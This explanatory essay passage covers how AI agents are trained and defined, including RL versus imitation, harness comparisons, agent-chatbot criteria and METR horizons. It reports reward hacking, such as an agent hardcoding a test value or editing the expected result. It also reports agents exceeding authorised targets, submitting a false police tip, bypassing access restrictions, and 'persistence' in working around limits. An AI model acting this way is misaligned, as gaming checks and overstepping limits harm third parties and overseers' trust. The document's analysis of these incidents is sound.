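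The finished model trailed OpenAI's Deep Research on BrowseComp, 43.4 percent to 51.5, but led on GAIA, a set of research questions, 70.9 to 67.4. These scores can't show how much the rewards contributed. The same laboratory's AgentFounder had similar mid-training but then learned only by imitation, and its final version scored 39.9 on BrowseComp and 72.8 on GAIA. Reinforcement learning may therefore have helped only on the questions that need the longest searches, but the two models also learned from different examples.

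### Separating imitation from reward

The CUA-Gym experiments come closer to an answer, because they include a score between the two stages. Wang and colleagues started with an open Qwen3.5 model of 35 billion parameters and tested it on OSWorld-Verified:

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 as released | 54.5 |
| After imitating 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 53 |
| After reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks | 62.1 |

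Training by imitation didn't improve the score, but the reward training that followed raised it by about 9 points. On a benchmark of 360 tasks, the small fall after imitation could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the later rise.

Imitation can still help with computer work. The released model could already operate a computer, so it had probably learned from recorded actions before the experiment began. The 3,578 runs were also meant only as a warm-up. In a separate test of imitation alone, doubling the successful runs from 3,000 to 6,000 clearly improved the score. A fair comparison would use the same amount of computing for each method, but Wang and colleagues didn't attempt one. They also ran their largest experiments only once.

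A Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters rose from 62.2 to 72.6, almost matching the 72.9 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose runs had supplied the demonstrations. The two models improved less, by 3.7 and 2.0 points, on WebArena, a browser benchmark whose sites did not appear in training. Much of what they learned was evidently specific to the kinds of task they had practised.

### Several actions in one turn

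During this training, the smaller model began to make multiple tool calls in some turns, which its developers had not asked for. The average rose from about one call per turn after imitation to between 1.4 and 1.9 during reinforcement learning, and attempts became 33 to 45 percent shorter with no loss of performance. The model was probably doing the same work in fewer turns rather than finding shorter routes, since packing the same actions into turns of 1.5 to 1.8 calls each would shorten an attempt by about that much.

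The agent grouped actions into a single turn when it could predict their results. To export a document, for example, it would click File, Export and PDF in one turn, since each menu opens in a predictable place. It did not group actions whose results it needed to see, such as those that depended on a response from the network.

None of the rewards measured speed, but every attempt had a limited number of turns. An attempt that ran out of turns usually scored less than one that finished, so the comparison within each group favoured attempts that used fewer turns. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour emergent, but the rules of the exercise also encouraged it, just as Tongyi's limit on length encouraged brevity.

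### Copying and trial

These results complicate the definition of an agent as a sequence model trained on sequences of actions, because the definition covers both copying actions and learning by trial. Reinforcement learning fits it because the model trains on rollouts, which are sequences of actions. When every attempt has an advantage of 1, the reinforcement learning loss even becomes the imitation loss.

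Learning to act by copying is much like learning language from text, but learning by trial differs in two ways. First, a collection of text stays the same whatever the model predicts, whereas in trial the model's current policy determines which sequences it learns from next. Those sequences can contain behaviour that was rare or absent in any recording, such as the grouped clicks. Second, trial requires a reward, a score from outside the sequences that can make the same command more likely after one attempt and less likely after another. A definition that mentions only the sequences leaves out the reward-based training to which OpenAI attributed its agent's ability to correct errors.

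In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, the product's developers say that, in the long term, reinforcement learning on top of existing models will probably be critical to the most powerful agents.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

A reward measures what the verifier checks, which may differ from what the developers want. An agent could pass the discount test by writing `price - 2 * percent`, which is right for the test's price of 200 but wrong for any other price. It could also change the test's expected result to 190. Either attempt would earn a reward of 1 and the same advantage as a proper repair. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the best-known failure of this kind of training.

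A shortcut can spread quickly even if it starts out rare. Suppose the model uses a shortcut in 1 percent of its attempts and those attempts always pass, while honest attempts pass half the time. If each round trains the model on its successes, the odds of the shortcut double every round, and after seven rounds it accounts for more than half of all attempts. People preparing recordings for imitation can check them for cheating before training starts, but in reinforcement learning new shortcuts can appear at any point during training, when the model is already learning from its attempts.

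Stricter checks help, such as testing the discount function on prices the agent hasn't seen. For the same purpose, CUA-Gym has one agent write the check and another build the answer. But its checks cover only the final state, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks can't be used to distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state.

Anthropic has measured the problem in its own training. In the coding environments where the risk of cheating the grader was highest, about 24 percent of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6 percent were actively exploitative, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the company's June 2026 system card. The rates for training as a whole may be much lower.

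Related behaviour can appear outside training. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol difficult or impossible hacking tasks with its usual safeguards switched off, the model went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, whereas GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say that rewards caused the earlier model's behaviour, but what it changed for Astra included how attempts were graded during reinforcement learning (*Safety overview*, 2026).

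## Whether the agent is the model or the model plus its surrounding program

OpenAI trained the model behind Deep Research to search and click, but the model couldn't open a page without a harness to carry out its tool calls. People who build agents disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. The AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais argued in 2025 that real LLM agents are models trained to act, and that systems in which prompts and fixed rules steer a model are workflows. By this standard, Deep Research was an agent because of how its model was trained, and the harness was not part of the agent.

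Trivedy (2026) takes the opposite view in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, writing that "Agent = Model + Harness". He works from the premise that a model alone mostly outputs text, and argues that everything else an agent needs therefore belongs to the harness, including the instructions at the top of the prompt, the tools and the files. Trivedy writes for LangChain, which sells software for building agents.

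Hugging Face divides the surrounding program into two parts. The scaffold shapes the model's behaviour through instructions, tool descriptions and rules for what stays in the model's history. The harness, in the narrow sense, calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. People commonly use "harness" to mean both parts.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, makes the formula exact by defining an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h = (C, U, T) is the harness. C selects what the model sees, U carries out its output and updates the state of the task, and T decides when to end the run. When the agent repairs the discount function, C puts the error message in the prompt, U runs `pytest`, and T ends the run when the model writes to the user. If C cut off the words "expected 180, got 190", the model would give different probabilities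 to its next actions, even though its parameters were the same. So even the policy depends partly on the harness, which is part of why Hugging Face distinguishes "policy" from "agent".

### Acting without training on actions

If agents are models trained to act, putting a model without such training in a loop shouldn't make it an agent. Researchers tried using models this way before training on actions was common.

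*ReAct* (2022) introduced a way of prompting a language model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The prompt contains one or more worked examples, in which a person has written down a thought before each action. The model continues in the same style, and a program carries out each action and adds the result. Google Research's *ReAct*, a summary of the work, gives success rates for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop):

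| Test | ReAct | Same model, actions without reasoning | Models trained by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 71% (2 examples) | 45% | 37% (about 100,000 examples) |
| WebShop | 40% (1 example) | 30.1% | 29.1% (about 90,000 examples) |

A large model trained on text could therefore act better than specialised models trained on actions. The comparison doesn't show that training on actions was useless, because PaLM was also a different and far larger model. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, ReAct got 27.4 percent right, while the best system trained for the task got 67.5 percent.

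*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success, attributing the results to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test tasks. It reports that changes as small as using synonyms affected performance. Reading these examples doesn't count as training, even though they are recorded sequences of actions, because it didn't change the model's parameters. If it did count, pasting a list of clicks into a chatbot would turn it into an agent under the definition.

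AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, gave the model much more freedom. A user supplied a goal, and the program had the model plan, criticise its own plan and choose tools without further guidance. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, compared four models in this kind of loop with models trained by imitation:

| System | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
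|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 24.0% | 48.5% |
| Trained by imitation | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Claude in AutoGPT | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 in AutoGPT | 12.0% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna in AutoGPT | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's lead is less than one task on WebShop and 24 games on ALFWorld, although on ALFWorld it was limited to 35 steps and the trained model to 50. The other three models did badly in the same loop, so the loop couldn't supply the ability to act. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may have included records of actions.

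AutoGPT did worse on the research questions in GAIA. *GAIA* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, calls AutoGPT's results disappointing. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) later listed an average of 5.0 percent for AutoGPT with GPT-4, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4 alone, 14.6 for GPT-4 with plugins that a person picked for each question, and 91 for people. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8 percent for Claude Opus 4 in a general-purpose harness. That score comes from GAIA's public questions rather than its private ones, and models had improved in many ways besides learning to use tools.

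These systems acted, often badly, without the training that Langlais requires. In both, the model chose the next step, which makes them agents rather than workflows by Anthropic's own distinction, though Langlais could reply that they were workflows because prompts steered them. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, finds that the user controls the loop in Aider, the program controls it in AutoCodeRover, and the model controls it in OpenHands. A developer could put the same action-trained model in all three. Whether a model was trained on actions is therefore a separate question from whether it decides the order of the steps, but Langlais's contrast treats them as one.

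### Training on actions without acting

Suppose an online shop records what its visitors see and click, and trains a sequence model to predict the next click. For a visitor looking at a full basket, the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to leaving, 0.3 to paying and 0.2 to looking at more products. The shop uses these forecasts to decide how many servers it will need in the evening.

This is a neural sequence model trained on sequences of actions, so it meets the definition. But few people would call it an agent, because it doesn't click anything. The shop could connect the same network to a program that draws a click from the probabilities and performs it in a browser. The combined system would then act, browsing the shop like an average visitor and abandoning half the baskets it fills. Adding this harness would not change the network's training or parameters.

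The network that labelled videos in the Minecraft project was a real model of nearly this kind. It learned from recorded play but couldn't have played the game, because its input had to include the frames that followed each action.

One way to save the definition is to require that something act on the model's predictions, but this brings the harness back into the definition. Another is to define an agent as simply a policy, as Welleck's lecture slides do. This usage is technically workable, and it makes the shop's forecaster an agent even if no one connects it to a browser. It is less useful for asking what a system will do, since that depends on what carries out the model's output.

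### Changing one part at a time

The software engineer Addy Osmani goes further than Trivedy, writing in *Agent Harness Engineering* that an average model in an excellent harness outperforms an excellent model in a poor one. Researchers can test such claims by changing only the harness, then only the model.

The most careful test so far also measured how much results change when nothing is different. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs. Claude Code and OpenCode have long instructions and specialised tools for files, while mini-SWE-agent has a single tool for running commands. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks went from pass to fail or the other way:

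| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same agent. Each harness scored highest with two of the seven models, and two harnesses tied for highest with the seventh. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

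There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two programs. Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length, but OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended for that reason. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. How the programs compare with one model is therefore weak evidence of how they will compare with another.

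Other experiments have compared the two kinds of change directly. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks with partial credit. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) used 65 tasks that involve making software faster. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports figures from another test, Claw-SWE-Bench, and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives results from a smaller grid. The table shows how many points separated the results being compared:

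| Source | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models; 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B | 10.9 to 14.8 in five harnesses; 32.9 and 45.6 in two |
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 | 6.1 to 12.5 |
| *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* | Up to 3.3, on average | Up to 12.7, on average |
| *Doc2Harness*, on Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 | 29.4 |
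| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 8.5 to 13.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 |

The model usually matters more, but the harness matters more in the last row, and the Claw-SWE-Bench figures are nearly equal. Some of the Claw-SWE-Bench spread may come from how well each harness was connected to the test. Liu and Han point out that one harness scored 19.1 percent there with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. The results in every row also depend on which models and harnesses were tested. Testing three similar models will make the model look unimportant, and including one broken harness will make the harness look decisive. An agent needs both a model and a harness to score above 0, so these experiments can compare working models and harnesses but can't divide an agent's ability between the two.

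*The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) concludes that "Half the agent is the harness". It relies on an early version of Harness-Bench, in which scores differed by 23.8 points between harnesses. In the current version, the harnesses' average scores across all ten models range from 60.2 to 67.4, a gap of about 7 points.

### When the model and the harness are built together

Swapping harnesses compares them fairly only if the model is equally familiar with all of them. Trivedy writes that companies now train the models for products such as Claude Code and Codex using the harness during training. The model gets better at using that harness's tools, but can perform worse when someone changes how a tool works. A low score in a new harness may mean that the harness is poor or that the model is unfamiliar with it.

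Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, examined open models whose developers had trained them on recordings from one harness, OpenHands. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses, along with the versions from before this training:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| The same, trained as SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
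| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| The same, trained by Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that scores differ more between harnesses after training. The trained Nebius model, for instance, scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The effect of training also varied by harness. It raised SWE-Lego's score by 23.6 points in OpenHands and by 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, which the model had never used, but lowered it by 10 in OpenCode, which couldn't read the format of the trained model's tool calls. The Nebius model gained 24.5 points in OpenHands and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. Most of what these models learned was useful in harnesses other than the ones they were trained in.

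Other results are also mixed. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found large gains from training in three of four harnesses and a moderate gain in the fourth. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved a Qwen model by only 0.6 points in Qwen's own harness but 22.6 points in Codex. The gain in Qwen's harness may have been small because the model already worked well there.

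Yao and colleagues measure how well a model and harness fit each other by comparing their score with what their separate averages would predict:

fit = score of the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Kimi-K3 averages 66.0 over the seven harnesses, Claude Code averages 65.9 over the ten models, and the overall average is 65.0. From these averages, the pair would be expected to score about 66.9, but it scores 60.0, so its fit is about −7. Neither the model nor the harness alone accounts for that 7-point gap. In *DCAS*, training changed the fit as well as the model, so the two effects are hard to separate.

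Researchers have tried several ways around this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses a new, minimal harness that none of the tested models could have trained on. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trains its model in many small harnesses so that the model's methods don't depend on one. *CoTrace* (2026) improves the harness and the model in turn and keeps a change only if it helps while the other part stays fixed. This raised a small Qwen model from 78 to 88 solved tasks out of 102, and *CoTrace* credits 4 of the extra tasks to the harness and 6 to the model. Repeated runs vary by about two tasks, however. The model's gains also didn't reliably carry over to other harnesses, so the 6 tasks measure what the model learned for use in that harness.

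The strongest models may be less tied to one harness. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 three times in Claude Code, where any advantage from training should be greatest, and it solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

### What models absorb from their harnesses

McAteer argues that models keep taking over work that harnesses once did. Engineers add a feature to the harness, developers train the next model with it, and then the engineers delete the feature. Reasoning before acting began as a prompt in ReAct, and models later learned to do it through training. McAteer also cites GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to continue working as its history is repeatedly shortened, and reports that Anthropic recently removed 80 percent of Claude Code's standing instructions.

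Some experiments show this kind of transfer directly. *Harness-S* (2026) used alternative harnesses to help train a model and found that useful behaviours could persist when the model returned to its original harness. Thangarajah and colleagues trained a model on 576 successful repairs, each recorded as a written plan followed by the work. All the recordings came from Claude Code, but the model also improved in other harnesses, so the planning it had learned carried over.

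Other evidence fits the claim without proving it. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800, yet current models do about equally well in both. The older Qwen3-32B scored 23.2 in Claude Code and 8.0 in mini-SWE-agent, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.2 and 79.3. The tests used different versions of the harnesses, and the newer test left out the 45 hardest tasks. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses.

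But a model can absorb only some of what a harness does. Qwen3.8-27B no longer needs Claude Code's long instructions to fix bugs, yet it scored 65.1 on Harness-Bench in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Better planning can't help if the harness misreads a tool call or discards an unfinished reply. In Hugging Face's terms, models can learn much of what the scaffold provides, such as when to plan or run a test, but something else still has to execute the command. Langlais's position therefore explains where an agent's skill comes from more convincingly than it explains what an agent is.

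Permissions are the clearest case of something that should stay outside the model. McAteer argues that a model that absorbs permissions has removed them. A model can learn to ask before it deletes a customer's files, but if it also approves its own requests, asking no longer limits what it can do.

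## How an agent differs from a chatbot

People propose six differences between agents and chatbots: agents have effects outside the conversation, use tools, repeat steps without a person, choose the next step, take on long tasks, and run on models trained on actions. A plain chatbot needs no permissions, because nothing happens outside the conversation until a person acts on its reply.

### Six systems, six criteria

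A useful criterion should sort familiar systems roughly as people already do. Here are six systems, each with a typical job:

- A plain chat model writes a 3,000-word guide to starting a vegetable garden.
- A chat assistant answers a question about a museum's opening hours. Its model may search the web once and must then reply.
- Code autocomplete suggests the rest of a line, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. Its model learned from recordings of programmers' edits.
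- A scripted customer-service bot deals with a lost parcel. Fixed code looks up the order, checks the delivery record, issues a refund and emails a receipt.
- A research assistant reads web pages for half an hour and writes a report comparing heat pumps.
- A coding agent repairs the discount function.

Most people would call only the last two agents. Suppose that those two and the two chat products all run on the same general-purpose model, whose training included trajectories. In the table, "wrong" marks an answer that puts a system on the opposite side from ordinary usage:

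| Criterion | Plain chat | One search | Autocomplete | Scripted bot | Research assistant | Coding agent | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses tools | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Repeats steps without a person | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Model chooses the next step | No | Once (wrong) | No | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Has effects outside the conversation | No | No | No | Yes (wrong) | No (wrong) | Yes | 2 |
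| Job would take a person over an hour | Yes (wrong) | No | No | No | Yes | No (wrong) | 2 |
| Model trained on actions | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |

Both agents use tools, but so do the museum assistant and the refund script. Searching helps the museum assistant give a better answer, and the user still decides what happens next.

Classifying systems by whether they repeat steps misplaces only the scripted bot, which carries out four steps with no one watching. Ordinary software has always worked this way, and hardly anyone would call a program that backs up files every night an AI agent. A step must also bring in new information from outside the model. A chat model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, trying one approach and dropping it for another, but it receives no outside results before it answers.

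If an agent is a system whose model picks the next step, the refund script is not an agent, because its programmers fixed the order of steps in advance. The museum assistant is harder to classify. Its model decides whether to search, but it makes that choice only once and then has to reply.

A test based on outside effects would wrongly count the script as an agent because it moves money, and wrongly exclude the research assistant because it only reads. What a system could do may matter more here than what it did on one occasion, since a browser that can open a page can usually also submit a form.

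Task length doesn't help distinguish agents from chatbots, whether it is measured by a person's time or the system's. The garden guide might take a person most of a day, but a chat model writes it in a minute or so. The agent finishes the discount repair in five steps, and a programmer might need only ten minutes for it. A minimum running time short enough to include the repair would probably include the garden guide too.

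Training on actions is the least accurate criterion for telling agents from chatbots, misclassifying three of the six systems. Companies use one general model in several products, so the model behind a plain chat window may have had the same training as the one in the coding agent. The criterion also wrongly counts autocomplete as an agent, because its model learned from sequences of edits and predicts the next one. It also excludes some systems that do act, such as PaLM, the text-trained model in the ReAct experiments, which acted in household games after reading two examples. Training on actions helps explain why some agents perform well, but it can't distinguish between two products that share a model.

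Two of the criteria together sort all six systems correctly. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, and it does so repeatedly, based on results it receives without a person relaying them. The refund script is not an agent because no model chooses its steps, and the museum assistant is not one because it has to stop after one search.

In *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead separate agents from chatbots by environment, sources of instruction, feedback, perception and capability. Perception is now a weak criterion, because chatbots accept photographs and some coding agents read only text. Zhu and colleagues consider the environment the most fundamental difference, since in their account a chatbot deals only with a person, while an agent works in software it can affect. Their point about feedback is closer to the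 combined criterion. A chatbot gets feedback when a user corrects its mistakes, whereas an agent also receives error messages and other signals from its environment.

### Cases near the boundary

The two criteria sort the six systems easily, but some others are harder to classify. In the original version of SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs, the prompt contained the relevant code. The model wrote a complete correction in one go and never saw whether it worked. Zhu and colleagues say that models used this way behave more like "semi-agents". The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the bugs with a simple search for relevant files. Researchers later gave models a terminal to look through files, edit them and respond to errors. By the combined criterion, the single correction is a chat reply containing code, while a system with a terminal is an agent.

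Raising the museum assistant's limit from one search to two, then to ten, would gradually turn it into the research assistant. One way to measure this difference in degree is the share of the model's turns that respond to a tool's result rather than to a person. In plain chat the share is zero. With one search it is one half, because the model writes a query after the user's question and an answer after the search results. In the five-step discount repair it is four fifths, and with 60 page visits it is 60 out of 61. No particular value marks the start of agency, which may be why people disagree about whether chat assistants that search are agents.

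The share can also change from one request to the next, so "agent" describes how a system handles a request at least as much as it describes the product. A coding agent asked "What does this function do?" may answer at once from text already in its history, as a chatbot would, and then make 200 tool calls on the next request.

Permission prompts put a person back into the process. If a programmer reads every command a coding agent proposes and refuses some of them, the model still chooses what to propose, but the programmer decides which commands run. If the programmer approves every command without reading it, the agent does just what it would have done without prompts.

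Someone using a chatbot might copy each command it suggests into a terminal, paste the output back and repeat until the problem goes away, without understanding any of it. This person does the harness's job by hand, only more slowly, and the model receives nearly the same sequence as it would in a coding agent. The difference between a chatbot and an agent is therefore whether someone exercises judgment between the model's output and its effect, rather than merely passing messages along.

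### A reply as an action

One could reject the distinction between agents and chatbots entirely, because in reinforcement learning terms a chatbot is an agent whose environment is the user. Its reply is an action, the user's next message is an observation, and the conversation is a trajectory. Developers also train chat models by reward, often using a score from another model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

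A chatbot's replies can count as actions under the formal framework, since Sutton and Barto allow almost anything to be an action. Replies also have real effects, because people act on them. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can cause harm without using any tool.

There is still a difference in what the two kinds of training reward. When developers score each chat reply separately, the quantity they try to raise is

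J = E[ R(h, a) ]

where h is the conversation so far, a is the reply and R is its score. Nothing that happens after the reply enters the formula. For an agent, the reward depends on the whole attempt:

J = E[ R(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T) ]

Each observation after the first depends on the agent's earlier actions, so an action can lead to reward by revealing information the agent uses later. Running the discount test doesn't fix anything, but the error message makes a correct edit more likely. A model scored on a single reply has no later turn in which to use the user's answer, so asking a question can only lower its score unless the scorer rewards questions.

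Developers can close this gap by training a chat model on whole conversations, with a score at the end. A question to the user can then raise the score through its effect two turns later, and the same formula covers both systems. Their observations still come from different sources. A shell runs the command it receives, whether or not the command makes sense, while a person can doubt a suggestion, ask someone else, misunderstand it or close the window. The objection therefore refutes any claim that chatbots don't act, but a narrower difference remains in whether a person's judgment comes before the effects or only after them.

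### What an error does

A case from July 2026 shows how much this can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages concerned an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and submitted it, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

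A chatbot could have written the same sentences if a user had asked for an example of a tip, but a person would have had to copy the invented sighting into the form and submit it. The instructions in Anthropic's test banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they didn't ban submitting forms. In a chat, a gap like that usually leads to an odd paragraph, but here it led to false information on a police website.

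The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after the model submitted it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it, so the spam filter prevented any harm from the model's action.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this incident with others in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. The report's three other categories are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassing a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to avoid a page-fetching tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found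 had minimal real-world effects.

Most of these behaviours are forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task. Persistence requires a loop that lets the model act again after a failure. A plain chat model that lacks some data can say so or make something up, but either way its turn ends. An agent that fails to get the data receives an error message and another turn, and it has learned in training that finishing the task brings more reward. Persistence is useful when a test fails but harmful when the obstacle is there for a reason.

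A person can catch a chatbot's mistakes before acting on them, but how many they catch depends on how carefully they read. Suppose 1 in 100 of a model's outputs contains a harmful mistake. If an agent takes 20 actions with no one checking, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If a person reads 20 chat replies and catches half the mistakes before acting on them, the chance is about 10 percent. If they catch 95 percent of the mistakes, it falls to about 1 percent. An agent can also detect its own mistakes, but only after acting, which is too late if it has already submitted a form.

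### How often it goes wrong

Rates of serious incidents vary greatly with the conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, where people seldom ask an agent to break into anything.

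At the other extreme, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no other cases as severe. Most of the records showed no sign of internet access, so dividing four by 481 million would understate the danger. A first scan found such signs in 9.2 million records, about 2 percent. That is a better denominator but still a generous one, since a web address in a record doesn't prove that the model could reach it. The search also excluded the British tests, and its count wouldn't include milder incidents such as the police tip.

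In all four incidents, Claude was given a hacking exercise and told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Whether its commands were harmless practice or a break-in depended on a network connection that the model didn't control, so neither the model's training nor its output is enough to tell how serious an error will be.

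### Longer tasks

Agents can also do work that chatbots can't do without a person relaying every result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Human experts do a set of mostly software tasks against the clock, agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

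P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply the success rate falls as t increases, and m is the horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. If m is 27 hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 75 percent of nine-hour tasks and 25 percent of 81-hour tasks.

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes that August, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that progress was still fast but getting harder to measure. Their update added tasks that take people far longer than the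 earlier ones.

METR explains that a horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon therefore wouldn't mean that an agent works alone for 27 hours. The people used for comparison are skilled but new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knows the code would be quicker.

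METR's definition of a task makes its measure relevant to the contrast with chatbots. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand separate calls to a model, could do them at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem, so no one can write the second repair before seeing what the first one did. A long horizon therefore requires a loop, and the garden guide would not qualify, however long it was. METR always tests a model together with a harness.

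The exact figures are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

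A second measure, the Remote Labor Index, gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. The figure predates the models released in 2026, so it is a baseline but weak evidence about current agents.

### How much people still do

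Within AI companies, agents now do much of the work between a person's request and a finished result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

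OpenAI later found that its agents' success varied widely by task. Without human help, they finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on models in training but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data from real work contradicts the long horizons. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolating in the style of METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for September 2026. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes.

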